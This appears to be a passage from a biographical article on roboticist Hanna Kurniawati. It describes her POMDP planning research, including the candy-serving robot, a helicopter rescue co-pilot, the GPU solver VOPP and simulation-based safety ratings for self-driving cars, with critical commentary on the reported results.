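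Those estimates keep changing as ABT samples more episodes, so an early comparison may be wrong. The solver, GPS-ABT, therefore stores its comparisons in a tree and switches to another branch when a result reverses. UCB1 chooses only among the points on the current branch. Seiler and colleagues proved that the method converges to the optimum if, at each belief the optimal policy can reach, the value of the actions has a single peak. If there are several peaks, the method may settle on a lower one.

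Seiler and colleagues tested GPS-ABT on a task resembling air hockey, in which a robot must knock a box into a goal while sensing only its rough direction. The robot earned 1,000 points for a goal and lost 10 for each move and 1,000 for entering a forbidden area. Ordinary ABT, looking three steps ahead, averaged −79 points with 9 possible actions, −5 with 36 and −74 with 81. Nine actions were too few for accurate shots, while 81 made the tree too large to explore in the one second available. GPS-ABT averaged 238 and 223 points under two settings. These differences are large, but the researchers gave no margins of error, and an average of 238 suggests that many attempts still failed. On a continuous version of Tag, GPS-ABT did about as well as the best versions of ordinary ABT.

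### The ethology paper and the honours of the period

GPS-ABT was a finalist for the best conference paper award at ICRA 2015, a leading robotics conference. *In-silico Behavior Discovery System*, by Wang, Kurniawati and colleagues, won a prize the same year at ICAPS, a conference on automated planning. It applies POMDPs to ethology, the study of animal behaviour, and is based on the view that many animals interact in optimal or nearly optimal ways. Finding out what they are optimising is hard because narrowing down the hypotheses can take more observation than is practical. The system represents each hypothesis as a different reward function in a POMDP, and lets ethologists compare several hypotheses at once with much less data. Wang and colleagues had already used POMDPs in 2013 to study how flying animals avoid mid-air collisions.

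The ICAPS prize was the Outstanding Student Paper Award, according to ICAPS's *List of Accepted Papers* and the first author's thesis (Wang, 2015). Kurniawati's biography calls it a best paper award.

Also in 2015, the Australian Computer Society gave Kurniawati a gold award as ICT researcher of the year, and she appeared on a list of the top 25 women in robotics. In 2018 she gave a keynote at IROS, another leading robotics conference, and was general chair of SIMPAR, a conference on simulating and programming autonomous robots.

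### A middle way

Kurniawati explained the aim behind these solvers in a podcast interview, Flyover Labs' *E70* (2016), using the example of a robot inspecting structures in a busy harbour. A cautious planner enlarges every obstacle to allow for errors, but with enough obstacles the enlarged shapes block every route and the planner finds no way to move. At the other extreme, a robot does little long-term planning and avoids obstacles as it meets them. Kurniawati wanted a middle course. The robot would estimate how likely different versions of its surroundings are, then decide whether a route is safe enough or it should first gather more information. Faster algorithms would let it revise its strategy as it went.

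She also described her "dream" of robots that could infer what they cannot see and use nearby objects as tools. Her example was a child of four or five left in a room with a jar of candy on a high shelf. The child may not be able to see the candy, but within an hour or so will work out that it is there and find a way to reach it, perhaps with a chair. For the next five to ten years, she hoped more modestly to solve problems in which a robot has very little information about its environment and many possible actions.

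### The candy server

Two years later her group had a robot serving candy to conference visitors. *POMDP-Based Candy Server* (Hoerger, Song et al., 2019) describes seven days of demonstrations at SIMPAR and ICRA 2018. Marcus Hoerger and Joshua Song were at UQ, and co-author Alberto Elfes was at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Kurniawati had moved to ANU by the time the paper appeared.

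A visitor put a cup anywhere on a table. A six-jointed arm had to pick it up, scoop candy from a box and set the cup down without spilling. The team had not calibrated the camera's position relative to the robot, so the estimated positions of objects were off by about 3 centimetres on average, roughly the cup's radius. ABT had to allow for that error, for visitors who moved the cup, and for a candy surface that changed after every scoop.

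Hoerger and colleagues divided the job into four POMDPs: picking up the cup, moving it over the box, scooping, and putting it down. At the time, online solvers with continuous actions could handle only three or four dimensions, so the team gave the arm 15 basic actions instead. Twelve of them each turned one of the six joints a fixed amount in one direction, and the other three opened the gripper, closed it or scanned the scene. In the picking problem, a successful grasp earned 1,750 points, a collision lost 250 and a scan lost 50. The relative sizes of these numbers mattered and could need tuning by hand, but the planner was not sensitive to their exact values.

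Because each movement was small, the robot had to plan many steps ahead. The benefit of a scan came only when the gripper was close enough to grasp the cup, which was often further ahead than the 10 to 15 steps that online solvers could usually manage. The team therefore added two longer actions. In one, the robot scanned and then approached the cup. In the other, it tried to grasp the cup and scanned again if it failed. In five test runs without these actions, the cup was moved once per run, and the robot never scanned again or picked up the cup.

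To avoid pauses, ABT planned each step while the arm was still carrying out the previous one. This kept the delay between an observation and the next action below 0.1 seconds.

The robot succeeded in about 98% of roughly 150 runs at the conferences, which implies about three failures. Hoerger and colleagues did not describe these, but they did report failures from later tests of picking up the cup:

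| Test | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Cup not moved | 20 of 20 |
| Cup moved twice | 19 of 20 |
| Cup moved four times | 20 of 20 |
| Cup moved six times | 18 of 20 |
| One obstacle | 19 of 20 |
| Three obstacles | 19 of 20 |

In one failure, the vision system badly misjudged the cup's position and the arm pushed the cup off the table. In another, the cup slipped during the grasp and rolled off. In both failures among obstacles, the arm knocked over a carton. To keep the number of states manageable, the model treated obstacles as enlarged boxes with fixed positions, so the team had gone back to the cautious method from the harbour example.

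For comparison, they ran a standard motion planner that aimed for the cup's most likely position. It picked up a stationary cup in 7 of 20 attempts. Under ABT, the robot sometimes nudged the cup a few times before closing the gripper, which reduced the uncertainty about where the cup was relative to the hand. Nobody had programmed the nudging as a separate step. The standard planner computed one path from one estimate, so a version that scanned again on the way would have been a harder test for ABT.

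The demonstration is good evidence for the middle way on a physical robot, but much weaker evidence for the dream of the child and the jar. The robot was given the cup's exact shape in advance, a printed marker identified the candy box, and the rewards specified that the cup was for scooping. In her 2021 review, five years after the interview, Kurniawati judged POMDPs practical for many realistic robot problems. But most solvers still worked well only with about 100 actions or fewer, and the usual methods were often insufficient for the many robot tasks that needed a look-ahead of 30 steps or more.

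## Australian National University: research group, public roles and views, since 2019

Sylvie Thiébaux, a computer science professor at ANU, had met Kurniawati at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. In 2019 Thiébaux asked whether Kurniawati would be interested in ANU's Computer Science Futures Fellowship. "It looked like a good opportunity, and so I applied," Kurniawati recalled in the university's *Robot co-pilots to make helicopter rescue faster, safer* (2021). After she accepted, the School of Computing nominated her for a second award, the ANU Futures Fellowship. The two fellowships let her set up a robotics lab and keep its staff.

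She started the school's robotics group that year and now leads the Robust Decision-making and Learning Lab. She was an associate professor in 2021 and 2022 and a professor by March 2023. She has also been deputy lead of Humanising Machine Intelligence, an interdisciplinary research project.

In March 2023 ANU announced her appointment as Professorial Chair for System Autonomy, Intelligence and Decision Making at SmartSat CRC, an Australian research centre for space technology. She probably still holds the chair in late 2026. ANU's InSpace profile, apparently her newest official biography, lists the chair and her keynote at ICRA 2025. SmartSat CRC's page *Professor Hanna Kurniawati* also lists it. Both pages are undated, and neither gives an end date for the chair.

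Kurniawati is almost certainly in the School of Computing, which is listed on her 2025 papers and in the text of her InSpace profile, although the profile's heading lists the School of Engineering. The InSpace profile also lists her as an Editor of *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, a leading journal. Another ANU profile lists her as a Senior Editor, but it appears to be older, so "Editor" is the safer title. She is a past president of the Australian Robotics and Automation Association and was program co-chair of ICRA 2022.

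### A helicopter co-pilot and inspection robots

Two grants from the Australian Research Council in 2021 shaped much of the group's work. The first, of $497,630, was for a robotic co-pilot for rescue helicopters, with the aerospace company Safran as partner. The partnership began in 2019, when Christophe Guettier, a Safran program manager, visited Canberra and met Kurniawati and Thiébaux. Their first grant application failed in 2020. Safran then paid for the work, and a second application, supported by early results, succeeded.

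Rescue helicopters usually fly without a co-pilot because they need the space for medical staff, equipment and passengers. Kurniawati wanted the system to adapt its suggestions to the pilot, who might be tired after hours of searching or unwilling to take risks. It would also have to deal with hazards such as a landing site where the slope and the weight of the people picked up would stop the helicopter from taking off again.

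The second grant was for the Australian Robotics Inspection and Asset Management (ARIAM) Hub, a $10 million programme on robots that inspect and maintain structures. Ian Manchester of the University of Sydney leads it, and Queensland University of Technology and ten industry partners take part. Kurniawati leads the ANU team and the hub's planning and control theme. Her group studies how robots should gather data for "digital twins", detailed computer models of structures. She gave the example of an underwater robot that has an oil rig's blueprint but meets currents, sea life and obstructions the blueprint does not show.

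Each grant has paid for a new online POMDP solver, and both build on an idea that Kurniawati and her doctoral-level collaborators at ANU published in 2023.

### Planning from a reference policy

POMCP and ABT have to try every action at a belief, which becomes very slow when a robot has many actions and must plan far ahead. In *Reference-Based POMDPs*, Kim, Karunanayake and Kurniawati (2023) avoided this by changing the problem. The user supplies a reference policy π₀, a rough guess at sensible behaviour, and the robot loses reward for departing from it. The size of the departure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

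With this penalty, the best policy has an exact formula. In the version that Kim and Kurniawati used two years later, it is

π(a | b) ∝ π₀(a | b) · exp(η · Q(b, a)),

where Q(b, a) is the expected reward of taking action *a* at belief *b* and continuing well afterwards, and η sets how freely the robot may depart from the reference. The solver only has to estimate averages by sampling from the reference policy. Kim and colleagues found that even a basic solver of this kind, RefSolver, did much better than POMCP on navigation tasks with long horizons.

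The weakness is that a bad reference gives a bad policy. Suppose one action is worth 10 points and another 8, and η is 1. If the reference gives each a probability of 50%, the formula raises the better action to 88%. If the reference gives the better action only 1%, the formula raises it to just 7%, and the robot takes the worse one 93% of the time.

Kim and Kurniawati (2025), in *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming*, solved this with PORPP, a solver that uses each improved policy as the reference for the next round. In the example, the better action's probability rises from 1% to 7%, 36%, 80% and then 97%. They proved that the policy approaches the optimum of the original POMDP if the calculations are exact. If the calculations are inexact, the bound on the loss depends on an average of the accumulated errors, whereas bounds for such methods usually depend on the largest error.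 This matters because an online solver has time to sample most beliefs only a few times, so it makes some large errors.

PORPP also needs a source of promising actions, which in the tests was a probabilistic roadmap, the subject of Kurniawati's thesis. The solver draws a possible state from the belief, picks a target such as a landmark or an accident victim, and finds a collision-free path to it on the roadmap. The first 10 or 15 steps of the path become one long action in the search tree. Because the roadmap does not account for uncertainty, PORPP has to determine which of these actions are worth taking.

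One test was a maze in which a drone did not know which of two places it had started from and could find its position only by touching a landmark. The other was a helicopter rescue in Corsica, the co-pilot project's main published demonstration. The helicopter had to reach two victims while no-fly zones changed without warning, which took at least about 150 steps. With ten seconds of planning per step, the success rates over 100 simulated runs were:

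| Planner | Maze | Corsica rescue |
|---|---|---|
| PORPP | 88% | 90% |
| RefSolver | 30% | 22% |
| POMCP | 13% | 0% |
| Roadmap actions without further planning | 29% | 0% |

POMCP chose from 16 straight-line moves without the roadmap, so its low scores partly reflect poorer actions. RefSolver is the better comparison for PORPP because both used the same roadmap actions, and the gap between their scores is large.

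The research is still far from producing the co-pilot that ANU described in 2021. The simulated helicopter moves in any direction at a fixed speed, and the model leaves out fuel, weight and the human pilot. Kim and Kurniawati planned to use more realistic helicopter dynamics next.

### Tens of thousands of simulations at once

PORPP also suits graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast when they apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Ordinary solvers use the results of earlier simulations to choose the next action, so parallel simulations must keep waiting for one another. PORPP draws its actions at random from the current policy and calculates the value of each belief with a formula, which removes most of the waiting.

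Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025), in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, used this to build VOPP, a solver that runs entirely on the GPU. VOPP stores the search tree as three tables, for beliefs, actions and preferences. In each round it runs up to 60,000 simulations in parallel, extends the tree by one level, and updates the preferences level by level from the bottom up. The ARIAM Hub funded the work.

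Its main competitor was HyP-DESPOT, a solver by Hsu, Lee and two colleagues that uses both the GPU and the ordinary processor. One test was navigation on a partly known map. The other was a version of Rock Sample with two rovers and 625 possible joint actions. The average rewards over 200 trials, by planning time per step, were:

| Solver | Navigation, 0.01 s | Navigation, 1 s | Two rovers, 0.01 s | Two rovers, 1 s |
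|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOPP | 8.8 | 11.9 | 31.1 | 58.8 |
| HyP-DESPOT | 3.1 | 9.3 | 14.3 | 47.9 |
| DESPOT | 0.3 | 8.7 | 10.4 | 20.9 |
| POMCP | −2.1 | −0.5 | −588.3 | 6.7 |

With 0.05 seconds per step, VOPP scored 50.0 on the rover task, slightly more than HyP-DESPOT with one second. The claim that VOPP is at least 20 times more efficient is based on this result. Hoerger and colleagues also reported that VOPP beat DESPOT and POMCP with a thousandth of their planning time. Those two solvers ran only on CPUs, so hardware accounts for part of the difference. DESPOT's score of 27.9 with ten seconds per step was also within the margin of error of VOPP's 31.1.

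VOPP also handled a rover problem with 3,025 actions, far more than the 100 or so that most solvers could manage in 2021. The available versions of the other solvers crashed on it. VOPP still needs a fixed list of actions, so when movements are continuous, someone has to choose a representative set beforehand.

In the last test, a simulated robot crossed a conference hall among 300 people, some shy and others curious. It could see where people were but had to infer from their movements whether they were shy or curious. It could also yell to make them back away. It reached the other side in all 250 trials. When everyone was shy, it took 77 steps on average, yelled 2.6 times and bumped into nobody. When everyone was curious, it averaged 124 steps, 12.3 yells and 0.8 collisions per crossing, which would be too many collisions for a robot in a real crowd.

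Kurniawati's reference-based work has also involved roadmap researchers from her student years. The Robust Decision-making and Learning Lab lists Lydia Kavraki, first author of the 1996 roadmap paper, as a co-author of a 2024 paper that uses a very fast motion planner to generate long actions. *Think Fast and Far* (2026) extends this method to four navigation and three manipulation tasks that need hundreds to thousands of steps, and reports much better results than POMCP and DESPOT.

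### Measuring how close a car comes to an accident

The second line of research uses POMDPs to test other people's robots. The New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) publishes crash ratings for car buyers, but its tests of automatic braking use a dummy pedestrian that follows a fixed course whatever the car does. Software updates can also change how a car drives long after its only test. In *An NCAP-like Safety Indicator for Self-Driving Cars* (2021), Cai Huang and Kurniawati proposed a test that adapts to the car and is quick enough to repeat after every update.

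Accidents are rare, so counting them takes a long time. Cai Huang and Kurniawati instead measured how much room for error a car leaves. The test starts with a safe trajectory, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of the car without being hit. The next step is to find the most similar trajectories that end in a collision. If a small change causes one, the car leaves little room for error.

The measure of similarity is the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each free to change speed but not to turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let both finish. The car's score is the average distance over many pairs of safe and colliding trajectories, and a higher score is better.

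Finding the colliding trajectories is a POMDP, because the car's reaction is unknown to the simulated pedestrian. The pedestrian receives a reward for a collision and a penalty for straying from the safe trajectory.

Cai Huang and Kurniawati proved a limit on how often very close pairs occur. If the distances have mean δ and variance *v*, the probability that a pair is closer than a small margin *m* is at most

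(v + 2mδ) / (v + δ²).

For example, with *v* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.1, the limit is 20% for a mean of 2 and about 8% for a mean of 4. The result applies to trajectories sampled in the test, so it does not give the probability of an accident on the road.

In simulation, simple controllers that braked earlier got higher scores. Each simulation took less than 11 seconds, and a full assessment took 15 to 30 minutes on a desktop computer. One machine-learning controller scored 2.31 with computer-generated safe trajectories and 5.70 with trajectories from real pedestrians, although it hit nobody in either case. A score therefore means little without other cars' scores on the same test. Cai Huang and Kurniawati suggested starting from regulators' existing test scenarios, which they thought would make regulators more likely to accept the method.

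In *A POMDP Approach for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars* (2024), Ang and Kurniawati improved the search for collisions. The earlier method combined two aims, hitting the car and staying close to the safe trajectory, in a single reward, so its results depended heavily on how the designer weighted them. Their solver, Constraint-Aware Tree (CAT), instead sets a series of distance limits and looks for a collision within each, using one search tree for all of them. A simulation that breaks one limit also breaks every tighter one, and a collision found within one limit also counts for every looser one. At each step, CAT follows the plan with the tightest limit that still gives a high enough chance of collision.

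Ang and Kurniawati compared CAT with STRIVE, a machine-learning method, on 327 traffic scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore. CAT found collisions in 205 scenes with three seconds of planning per step and in 211 with six. STRIVE found collisions in 162, or 142 after excluding those in which the attacking car broke traffic rules, for instance by driving across a road divider. CAT had ten attempts per scene and STRIVE one, because STRIVE gives the same answer every time. But CAT succeeded in about 88% of its attempts in the scenes it solved, so with one attempt per scene it would have solved about 180. CAT took less than 30 seconds to find each collision, and STRIVE took more than six minutes.

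They then ranked four leading driving programs in a simulator, on a pedestrian crossing and a lane merge, each with wet and dry roads. In every case, programs with higher scores had fewer collisions in a separate set of 5,000 simulated runs. One program, NEAT, was safer at the crossing on a wet road than on a dry one because it drove more slowly and braked earlier. The lane-merging ranking also agreed with a public leaderboard's figures for collisions with vehicles. The crossing ranking did not agree with the leaderboard, perhaps because other traffic there slows the cars down. Four programs and two situations are a small basis for a consumer rating, and all the evidence comes from simulation.

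SmartSat CRC partly funded this study, which has no direct connection with space. The work was still under way in December 2025, when Ang gave a talk at ANU on assessing robots from the user's point of view, according to Higher Education Whisperer's *Testing the Saftey of Smart Cars* (2025).

### Reliability and goals

Kurniawati's public statements since 2019 are mostly about reliability. In the abstract for a 2022 University of Sydney seminar, *Robust Decision-Making in Non-Deterministic and Partially Observable World*, she wrote that few autonomous systems work reliably outside a carefully structured factory floor. She gave uncertainty as the main reason and called the technology for making good decisions under uncertainty "still lacking". On her web page, she lists both robotics and the assurance of autonomous systems as applications of her research.

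Kurniawati made her fullest case for POMDPs in a 2021 review, arguing that roboticists had given them up as impractical "at the expense of robustness". She expects the benefit to be greatest where few strategies work, as in cluttered or confined places. She named five obstacles for solvers: large numbers of states, of actions and of observations; long planning horizons; and movements that take a lot of computation to simulate.

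Kurniawati has argued that a rough model of a robot's errors is often enough, in reply to the common objection that nobody has an accurate one. She cited the candy-serving robot, whose model came from a little data. Her car-safety research shows that leaving errors out of a model can matter, though. The simulated pedestrian's model left out errors in the car's braking. For the controller that braked latest, the two sets of safe trajectories gave clearly different scores but almost the same collision rate, about 80%. Cai Huang and Kurniawati attributed this to the missing errors and suggested assuming more uncertainty than the known sources account for.

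Reliability in this sense means pursuing a given goal well despite errors and missing information. A POMDP solver cannot determine whether the goal is the right one, because people write the reward function. In the crowd test, the robot lost 200 points for bumping into someone and 25 for yelling. In the Corsica test, the helicopter lost 20 points for each step in a no-fly zone and gained 20,000 for completing the mission. A better solver follows such trade-offs more closely, including any mistaken ones.

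The review discusses reward functions mainly as a technical matter. Kurniawati wrote that they are easier to set when they only have to describe how desirable each state is, and not also guide the solver's search, but that such reward functions require more capable solvers. Her plans for the helicopter co-pilot address goals more directly, since its advice would depend on how much risk the pilot wanted to take. She has no documented public position on AI regulation, autonomous weapons or catastrophic risk from AI.
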